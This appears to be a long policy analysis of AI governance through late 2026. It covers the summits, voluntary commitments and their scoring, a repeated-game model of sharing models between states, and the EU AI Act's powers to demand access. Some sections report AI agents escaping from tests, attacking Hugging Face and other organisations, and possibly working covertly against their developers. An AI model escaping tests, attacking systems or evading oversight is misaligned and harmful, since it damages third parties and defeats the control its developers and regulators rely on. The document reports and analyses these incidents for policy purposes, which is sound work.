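The evidence that the agreements changed subject is much stronger. In 2023 governments discussed catastrophic harm and outside testing. In 2024 companies promised to set limits beyond which they would not deploy a model, and ministers planned to work on such limits together. The Paris signatories mentioned these efforts in a single paragraph. In New Delhi, the countries left out frontier models, and the companies pledged to study jobs and languages.

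The purpose of the summits also changed. According to TIME, governments first designed them to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) described the Delhi meeting as a venue where governments struck deals with AI companies, most of them American. OpenAI, for example, announced a programme for India that began with the Tata Group. Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the investments, which it put at $200 billion, as much prominence as the declaration.

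*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), by contrast, welcomed the turn away from "theoretical hazards" and towards spreading AI's benefits. For a country with few data centres and few trained staff, affordable computing may well have been more urgent in February 2026 than testing models it could not yet use. In April, however, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, which made cyber risks look less theoretical. The governments that had met in New Delhi had no common plan for deciding who should be able to use the model.

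The earlier promises were not strong either. The 2023 statement on testing let each government decide what it could appropriately share, and the phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the Seoul commitments. Nobody cancelled those commitments in New Delhi, and the network of safety institutes continued its technical work outside the summits. The main change between 2023 and early 2026 was that the summits gave less attention to a problem their agreements had never solved. The G7 then returned to frontier models at Evian because the export order had made the subject unavoidable.

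### More forums

The number of forums has grown since 2024, when there were already many. That year, the leaders in Seoul listed the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI as places for cooperation. The Paris signatories asked governments to avoid duplication but also endorsed two more UN bodies. Since then, Macron has proposed his platform of democracies, and governments have signed the Paris Call.

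Having several forums need not be a problem if they do different jobs. A country's finance ministry can study bank stability in the G7 while its testing institute compares methods with its counterparts in a separate network. The agreements in the table share many members and rarely contradict one another, mainly because most of them require so little.

Rivalry begins when joining one arrangement counts against membership of another, as when the State Department reportedly warned partners in August 2026 that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. It also begins when two leaders want the same subject handled in opposite ways, as London and Washington did that autumn. This kind of fragmentation is newer than the others and hardly visible in the summit texts, which everyone could sign because signing did not require choosing sides.

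### The competing tracks of autumn 2026

Within eight days in September, three different approaches to AI safety came out of meetings that President Trump attended or hosted.

The British proposal came first. Prime Minister Andy Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September, during the UN General Assembly, and told business leaders that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards" for protection against AI's dangers. Business Standard reported that he hoped Britain could be an honest broker between other countries. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

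On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a Super Intelligence Dialogue, Axios reported. Beijing's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides were to hold their next exchange by November. An incident channel could benefit everyone, because if an AI agent from one country breaks into a power company in the other, a quick explanation may keep officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the talks include only the US and China, and give other countries no say in who may use American models.

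The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six American companies, followed on 29 September. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it reflects Trump's view that American developers should largely police themselves. It still has more means of verification than any of the international texts in the table, because the companies have accepted outside audits and board reviews with deadlines. Foreign governments are not parties and have no right to the results, so they depend on the auditors being competent and on the companies or Washington sharing the findings.

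Burnham still plans to pursue common safety standards through the G20, a forum of the largest economies, when Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. On 30 November he said the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI. He promised to put the issue at the top of the G20's agenda and said he hoped for a global agreement, according to The Jakarta Post.

The G20 is a sensible choice because it includes the United States, China, India and the EU. But it works by consensus, so Trump can keep anything he calls a globalist scheme out of its joint declarations. His government signed in New Delhi, which suggests it objects to common rules and not to every common text. Burnham may therefore get a declaration of voluntary principles like the ones the summits have already produced. A stronger text would probably need a smaller group of willing countries, and the United States, which has the most control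 over frontier models, would not be among them.

Common standards would have some value even without Washington. If many countries asked for the same tests, a developer could satisfy them with one set of results, and a small institute could rely more easily on another's work. But Burnham's published aims concern safety and don't include a right for other governments to use or examine American models, so even complete success at the G20 might not change who gets access.

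### The case for small groups, and who is left out

The table gives some support to the case for small arrangements. Ten countries and the EU produced the most specific plan on testing, while the 87-country declaration contains nothing comparable. The agreement that provided for access to models had two parties. After Evian, the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, argued for dealing with global problems through partnerships and flexible coalitions.

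Agreements with many signatories tend to use wording that nobody minds, because each signatory can object to a sentence. A state that shares a working attack method or an unreleased model also has to trust every recipient, and no American president would share either with all the supporters of the New Delhi Declaration, which include Russia and Iran. Macron's platform starts from the same concern. He wants to keep frontier models from authoritarian regimes and from people who threaten others' cybersecurity, while democracies still cooperate with each other.

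The objection to small groups is that they leave out the states most exposed to decisions made elsewhere. Of the 87 countries on the New Delhi list, 53 belong neither to the EU nor to the group of ten that agreed on testing in 2023. The 53 include China and Russia, but also Kenya, Nepal, Fiji and many others that have no leading AI developer and little to offer in a negotiation with Washington. The June order applied to these countries' hospitals and ministries just as it did to Germany's, but Germany could raise the matter with Lutnick over dinner.

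India, a country of 1.4 billion people, falls between these groups. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended Evian as a guest, which most of the 53 could not do, and argued that democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect critical infrastructure. According to Clubic, which cites the *Financial Times*, organisations in India were among those using Anthropic's restricted models before the order. Jett and Perlo (2026) reported in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that India had argued at its own summit, four months before Evian, that Washington and Beijing should not decide AI's future alone.

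A small group can make promises that benefit outsiders, which makes the choice less stark. In 2023, the ten countries and the EU planned to share test results with any country where a model would be deployed, including countries that had not signed. But outsiders would have no vote on the decisions that hurt them in June: which models to test, what counts as safe to share, and when to cut off a foreign customer.

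Small groups can also fail to agree. The G7 could not agree on trusted partners even though the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were in the room and all favoured cooperation. Altman told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". The obstacle was one government's position, which would have prevented agreement in a group of any size.

Another weakness of a club of democracies, which Bitter raises about the G7, is that it excludes China. States without access to American models may well turn to Chinese open-weight ones, which the club could not withdraw or control. The Seoul commitments are stronger in this respect than anything the G7 has agreed, because the Chinese companies Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai signed them, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

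## Whether voluntary commitments hold when access is contested

By late 2025, none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework it had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Five signatories from other countries had not published one either, so only 12 of the 20 had kept the promise. This promise is among the easiest to check, since anyone can look for a framework on a company's website, but it is much harder to find out whether a company follows its framework.

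### What the scoring studies found

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight earlier commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The commitments cover subjects such as outside testing, protecting model weights and labelling AI-made images. The researchers broke them into 30 indicators and gave a company a point for each one if its own public documents showed that it had acted. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

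*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit, using criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues wrote it for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | 2023 White House commitments | Safety frameworks promised in Seoul |
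| Sample | 16 companies | 12 companies |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100% |
| Evidence | Companies' public documents up to 31 December 2024 | The text of the frameworks |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83.3% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Middle | Mean 53.3%, median 50% | Median 18% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13.3% | Cohere, 8% |

The frameworks score lower partly because the researchers held them to a stricter standard. Even a framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would score only 54%.

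Neither study observed what the companies do. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose this gets no credit from Wang and colleagues. Stelling and colleagues score the written commitments in each framework without checking whether companies keep them. They do mention that xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%.

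The White House study found especially little evidence that companies protect their model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% matches the individual scores. Protecting weights matters for any access policy because anyone who steals them can use the model regardless of the policy.

Sharing information with governments was also rare. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for it, because both had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute was to receive major new models before and after their release.

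The frameworks' wording makes them hard to enforce or even check. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps, including a pause in development, and seven of the 12 have nothing on internal audits. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who grades such commitments directly must rely heavily on interpretation. One alternative is to turn each commitment into specific controls that a reviewer can check. But the company, or a firm it hires, would identify or design those controls, so the company could make the test easier to pass.

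### Anthropic's promise to pause

Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The old policy included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

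The change is defensible because a company that stops while its rivals build an equally dangerous model loses customers and influence, and the public gains little protection. But a pause that depends on having a lead is least likely when several companies are closely matched, which is also when each is under the most pressure to hurry. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

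At Seoul, companies promised to hold back any model whose risks stay above their thresholds, with no exception for a close race. Anthropic's new policy seems hard to reconcile with that promise, though a breach would be difficult to prove because each company sets its own thresholds.

This promise also mattered to governments without access to the models, because they could at least hope that the developer would stop if its own tests went badly. They now have to consider how far ahead of its rivals the developer is.

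### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI went the other way in the autumn and let outsiders see more. On 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four organisations that would examine its models from inside the company. Their tasks, as described by IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, differ considerably:

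- Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. They will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The two organisations still have to agree on the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
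- Transluce has six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI uses to check models' behaviour after training. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, which include working with an external auditor or evaluator. So a voluntary pledge made in September had led to named assessors and agreed tasks by mid-November. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, outside investigators had spent only six days at the company.

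But the agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In September Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. thezvi points out that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to some of its staff. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which the scoring studies could not assess from outside.

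OpenAI also keeps considerable control over the evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article takes these terms from Apollo's announcement. However, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove only confidential details, not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

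All four assessors are private organisations, and the announcement gave foreign governments no access. AISI's separate test of GPT-6.2 Astra that month lasted four days, whereas Apollo's team will have four months, along with training data, earlier versions of the models and conversations with researchers. Other governments may learn something from the published reports, but OpenAI has not promised them the underlying evidence.

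OpenAI was also under outside pressure, so it is hard to tell how much the accord contributed. IT Pro reports that California sued the company that week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Competition between the companies gave Anthropic a reason to weaken a promise in February, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to match a stronger one in September.

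### When an unenforced bargain lasts

A government that stops sharing models with another does not lose customers or get sued by a state attorney general. An agreement between governments to share models therefore has to be what political scientists call self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because it would be worse off breaking it. A simple model of repeated exchange shows when this is possible.

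Suppose a state has to decide, with each new generation of models, whether to let its companies share them with a partner's testers. Sharing increases the risk to the state's own security by c. For example, a model could leak, or the partner could use it to find flaws that the state has not fixed yet. In return, the state receives the partner's findings, which have value b. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, for instance, Britain's institute tested the model and gave its results to the American one, according to FedScoop.

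The state also cares about later rounds, but discounts each one by a weight d, between 0 and 1, relative to the round before it. If d is 0.9, a benefit in the next round counts for 0.9 of the same benefit today, and one in the round after that counts for 0.81. A government that expects to leave office soon, or doubts that the partnership will last, has a low d.

A state that always shares gains b − c in every round. Its total is

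(b − c) + d(b − c) + d²(b − c) + … = (b − c) / (1 − d).

A state that refuses saves c and still receives b in that round, assuming the partner's findings from earlier work are already on their way. The partner then ends the exchange for good, so the state gets nothing in later rounds and its total is b.

Sharing therefore pays if (b − c) / (1 − d) ≥ b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives b − c ≥ b − d × b, which simplifies to

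d × b ≥ c.

The findings the state can expect from the next round, discounted for the wait, must be worth at least as much as the risk it could avoid today. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this condition works.

| Situation | Benefit b | Cost c | Lowest d at which sharing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| More dangerous models | 3 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| Better testing at home | 1.5 | 2 | None below 1 |

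A government with a d of 0.8 would share at the starting point but refuse once the models became more dangerous, even if its partner had always kept its side of the bargain. If the government's own testers improve so much that the partner's findings are worth only 1.5, the government loses 0.5 every time it shares, so it would refuse however patient it was.

More dangerous models need not end the exchange, because warnings about them are also worth more. If the value of the findings (b) rises from 3 to 4.2, the same 40% increase as in the risk (c), the threshold stays at 0.67. Sharing becomes harder to sustain only if the risk grows faster than the value of the findings.

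### The bargain over AISI

The White House's request to withhold models from AISI in September 2026 partly fits this account. The official who defended it wanted US systems secured before partners got the models, so in effect the official considered c too high for the moment. The US government may also have valued AISI's findings less than AISI did, though the US testing centre is much smaller than AISI.

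The model fits later events less well. In the model, a refusal ends the exchange for good, but AISI kept publishing its findings on American models while British ministers lobbied for access, and the US administration dropped its request within weeks. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he thought had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. The story mentions no British threat to withhold anything.

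Perhaps c changes within each round, because the risk to the United States is highest before its agencies have used a new model to check their own networks and falls as they fix what they find. In that case the best American policy would be a short delay, which is what the official described. But the public accounts don't show whether US agencies had finished that work when the request ended, so this is a guess.

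A British threat to end the exchange would also have been hard to believe, because Britain would have lost its early view of American models just to deprive Washington of one set of test results. A temporary suspension would have been more believable, but it would have had to last long enough to outweigh what the United States gained by refusing. With b at 3, c at 2 and d at 0.9, the United States gains 2 today by refusing and loses 1 in every round Britain sits out. After discounting, the loss is 1.71 over two missed rounds and 2.44 over three, so Britain would have to stay away for three generations of models to make the refusal a net loss.

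In another respect, the model overstates the gain from refusing. AISI cannot report on an AI model it never receives, so the United States loses part of b as soon as it refuses. If half the benefit comes from tests of the newest AI model, refusing is worth 1.5 in the starting case, and sharing becomes the better choice once d reaches 0.33 instead of 0.67. This may help explain why an exchange without penalties lasted as long as it did. It also means that testing access is easier to sustain than access for a partner's own defence, because defensive use gives the supplier fewer findings about the AI model.

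Narayan told Bloomberg that when a country relies on another's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In the model, this is a reason for a lower d. A government that doubts it will still have access next year has less reason to plan around that access.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the United States is a single decision-maker, but Anthropic and OpenAI hold the AI models and have interests of their own. Expert testing helps them find weaknesses before criminals do, and a good result from a respected institute helps reassure customers. They also have reason to avoid a quarrel with a government that can close foreign markets to them. According to Stan, the official who defended the September request gave "Because they're American companies" as one reason. But the two companies treated AISI differently in early September, and Anthropic gave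 the institute no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, according to the Bloomberg story.

There are therefore several exchanges, and one can recover before another. On 12 October Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the two, only OpenAI is publicly known to have given AISI a new model since.

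Britain also has a weaker bargaining position because it has no company that makes models like Mythos, so it can't respond to a refusal by withholding one of its own. It can offer skilled testers and a market. According to NDTV Profit, some British politicians wanted stricter regulation of American developers, which the companies would presumably like to avoid. A government that includes regulation in the negotiations has more to offer than test results, but it may also provoke Washington, which objects to foreign rules on American technology.

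Domestic politics can quickly change the value of the same exchange. President Trump had rejected international regulation of AI, so visible deference to British testers would have been awkward for him. Prime Minister Burnham had presented Britain as an honest broker on AI and needed AISI to have models to test. These considerations probably made London value access more than it would have for the findings alone.

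A refusal could also damage the United States' reputation with other allies. Canada, Japan and South Korea could all see how Washington treated a close ally, and they may now put less trust in an American promise of access. That would weaken those relationships even if Britain never retaliated. The damage is smaller when the other countries have no alternative supplier, and in 2026 they mostly had none for the strongest models.

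The model also assumes that everyone can tell when a state has refused. In September it was unclear for weeks whether one had, and British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. A partner that ended the exchange at the first sign of trouble might do so over a security review that was about to finish. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described computer tournaments between strategies for repeated exchange. Britain was even more lenient than the winner, tit for tat, which answered each refusal with one refusal and resumed as soon as the other side did.

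Finally, the terms of the exchange are fixed in the model. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long time horizon makes an agreement easier to keep, because each side has more to lose. But it can also make an agreement harder to reach, because each side will live with the terms for longer and so gains more by holding out for better ones. This may partly explain why ENISA and Anthropic spent a summer arguing over the type and extent of access, though the US export order also delayed them.

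### Whether good compliance means much

The United States did not violate the summit declarations when it cut off foreign users in June, but only because the declarations contained no promises to those users. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar point about treaties in general in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996).

They were answering Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally keep their agreements. The Chayeses thought most breaches come from unclear wording, limited capacity or the time it takes to make changes, and that deliberate cheating is less common. Clearer rules, openness and practical help would therefore do more good than sanctions.

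Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that states usually comply with treaties, but suspected that many treaties ask for little more than the members would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would without it. Deep agreements need stronger enforcement because each member has more to gain by cheating while the others comply. Under the condition d × b ≥ c, even a very impatient government keeps a promise that requires almost no sacrifice, because c is close to zero. We therefore can't infer from its compliance what it would do if c were high.

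The scores for the White House commitments show some of this pattern. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies scored 92.2% on average for labelling AI-made images and sound, but many earned those points because their models don't generate either. They scored only 34.4% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and lowest for protecting model weights. Both commitments take more money and effort. The low score for weights may partly reflect secrecy, though, since companies have good reason not to describe their security in public.

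The study can't show how much the commitments changed company behavior, because nobody knows what each company would have done without them. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, the companies that signed first were already more careful, and signing didn't necessarily make them more so.

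Political scientists have debated the same problem with the International Monetary Fund. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had formally accepted the fund's rule against restricting payments for ordinary trade were less likely to impose such restrictions, which she attributed to concern for their reputations. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these governments had differed from the others before they accepted the rule, and that this accounted for much of the apparent effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins reanalysed the data with a different method that year and still found that the commitment made a difference. A promise can therefore have some effect even if the most willing states sign first, but detecting that effect takes careful comparison.

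Chayes and Chayes's argument also fits AI better than the low scores suggest. Two researchers who had studied the White House commitments closely still disagreed on almost a quarter of their initial scores, largely because the wording was vague. Companies may well misread the same wording. The measures Wang and colleagues recommend don't require penalties. They are precise commitments, tailored to each company's business, and public reports on what signatories have done, for instance after six months.

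Another reply is that shallow agreements can become deeper. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did not require states to cut the chemicals that damage it. The Montreal Protocol required cuts two years later, and governments then tightened it until they had agreed to phase out the main chemicals. But the protocol also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, so its success also supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument.

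Voluntary safety frameworks are starting to become enforceable in a similar way. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the framework it published, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The EU lets companies demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. But a company that expects a fine for breaking a commitment has a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely.

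In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to work together on a common approach to testing, according to FedScoop. AISI got early access to models through voluntary arrangements with the companies. Neither the agreement nor these arrangements prevented the September request. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect this where cooperation is burdensome and refusing it carries no penalty. Yet talks restored access without any known retaliation, as Chayes and Chayes would have hoped. Voluntary commitments will face a harder test when Washington considers a model too dangerous to share even after its own agencies have finished with it.

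## What governments without assured access can do

A government that cannot rely on Anthropic, OpenAI or Washington for access can demand it by law, run open-weight models, build its own or negotiate guarantees. Of these, only a negotiated guarantee could give an agency such as ENISA a model like Mythos on the day of its release, and only if Washington agreed to it.

### The EU's legal right to examine a model

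Until August 2026, EU regulators could examine a restricted model only if its developer volunteered access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed this out when OpenAI offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power under the AI Act to compel developers to provide access. The office still prefers to start with informal talks about compliance and uses its formal powers only if those fall short, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

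Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from the maker of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole. The office must first consult a board of member states, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. Its request for access must state the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

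The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lists source code, model weights and the servers that run the model among the things the Commission can ask to access, and lets it ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. The developer may not add restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. On paper, this is more access than OpenAI gave its outside assessors in November, since OpenAI kept the right to withhold information from at least one of them.

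A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The same limit applies to other breaches. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, but gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for refusing access.

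Article 92 of the EU AI Act provides access only for testing. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. The article does not let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use the model to find flaws in a hospital's software, so an EU government that wants access for defensive work still has to ask for it.

The office is also short of staff. Before August, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Christoph cites Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 joined the safety team, it would be about half that size. Few outside experts can evaluate frontier models, and many of those who know the models best have had contracts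 with the developer in the past year, which the Commission has to consider when it appoints them.

### What the Commission has asked for

The Commission has used Article 91 several times. In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Some requests concerned copyright and training data, and others covered security, the use of outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak's story appeared three days earlier.

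On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It asked, among other things, how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that these did not give an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In those cases, the Commission cannot get the information by asking the companies for it.

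Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), by the French technology site KultureGeek. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both in December, or in January if the decision slips. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. By that account, the Commission has not yet used Article 92 against either company.

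### Models the Act may not reach

The AI Act covers a general-purpose model once its developer places it on the EU market, and excludes research, testing and development before then. The agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not apply to the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the exclusion also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. An agent loose on the open internet is arguably in such conditions, even if nobody intended it. Bloomberg's sources mention another argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research.

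Developers also use new models internally before they sell them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). Pistillo finds the best argument that the EU's AI Act covers such models in one of its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But the recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly counts only some internal uses as placing a model on the market. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, and even his broadest reading requires a link to the EU, such as staff there who use the system or its output.

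The Act may reach Mythos 5.1 even though Anthropic offered it in September only to organisations in the United States. Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, which Europeans could buy, and Article 92 applies to models, whatever name a company sells them under. The AI Office could therefore argue that it may examine the shared model with the safeguards off, because testing only the public version would miss what somebody could do after a jailbreak. Anthropic might reply that the version without safeguards never entered the EU market, and no court has decided the point.

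| Status of the model | Example | Whether the Commission can demand access |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in the EU | Fable 5.1 | Yes |
| Restricted version of a model on sale in the EU | Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 | Arguable |
| Offered only outside the EU, in any version | A future model for US agencies alone | Probably not |
| In use inside the developer | GPT-4 before its release | Disputed |
| In testing before release | GPT-6.2 Astra in early November 2026 | Not during the test, in the Commission official's view, unless the model gets out and affects the EU market |

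A developer can thus avoid the law by keeping its models out of the EU market. Under Commission guidelines, when another company builds a model into its product, the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land. The law is therefore of little use to a government that wants access to restricted models, since withholding them is the easiest way to avoid it.

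The law also does not let the AI Office insist on testing a model before it goes on sale. The Office learns of the most advanced models early, because developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one. AISI has no legal powers, but it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

A conflict with the US government would be worse. Suppose the Commission requests access to a model while a US order bars foreigners from it. The company would risk criminal penalties in the US if it granted access and a fine in the EU if it refused. It would almost certainly follow the US order, and it might withdraw the model from the EU to limit the fine.

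### Whether enforcement makes sharing less likely

So far, there is little sign that the Commission's questions have made AI companies share less. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 within weeks of the first information requests. OpenAI announced its work with NATO and three European cyber agencies on 17 November, eleven days after the Commission's second round of questions about the incidents. But answering questions is a small burden for a company. Formal proceedings, which could end in a large fine, might change how much a company shares.

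Companies are likely to volunteer less if their incident reports can become evidence in a case. Lawyers will want to read each report before it goes to Brussels, and it may contain only what the Act strictly requires. The Act discourages outright concealment, because a company can also be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. It does less to encourage companies to call early and informally about an odd test result.

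Washington's reaction is harder to predict. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to raise tensions. The administration could retaliate by asking Anthropic or OpenAI to leave ENISA off the list for the next model. It has already made such requests on security grounds, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a new one was motivated by security or retaliation.

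The Act's strongest measures would also reduce access. The Commission can make a developer restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. These powers are sensible against a dangerous product, and Virkkunen has said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. But an agency that wants Mythos for defence wants it for the same capabilities that make it dangerous. A ban would leave Europe's defenders without it while attackers elsewhere waited for an open-weight equivalent.

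A settlement might serve Europe better than a fine. Under Article 93, a company can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often change their conduct to end an investigation. Anthropic or OpenAI could offer to let the AI Office test each new model before release. The Commission cannot demand this by law, but it could enforce the commitment once it was binding. The access would still be only for testing, and a US order could still prevent it.

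The EU can also use law to reduce its need for access. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, told IAPP that the EU was relying on existing security rules while it pressed for access to Mythos. These include NIS2, a directive on the security of essential services, which 21 of the 27 member states had written into national law, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which will require connected devices to be secure by design from December 2027. A router with fewer flaws is safer no matter who has the best model, but older equipment will stay in use for years.

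### Running open-weight models

A government can download an open-weight model this week and run it on its own computers to scan secret source code, without sending any of the code to a US AI company. The US government cannot shut off a model run this way.

Open-weight models are less capable than closed ones. In July 2026, AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months by comparing the release dates of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of closed models that performed about as well.

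A lag of a few months can leave open models well behind on cyber tasks. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as an open model that is 4 months behind (2^(4/4.7)), and 2.8 times as long as one that is 7 months behind. If the closed model can do a job that takes an expert ten hours, the open one can do a job that takes between three and a half and five and a half hours.

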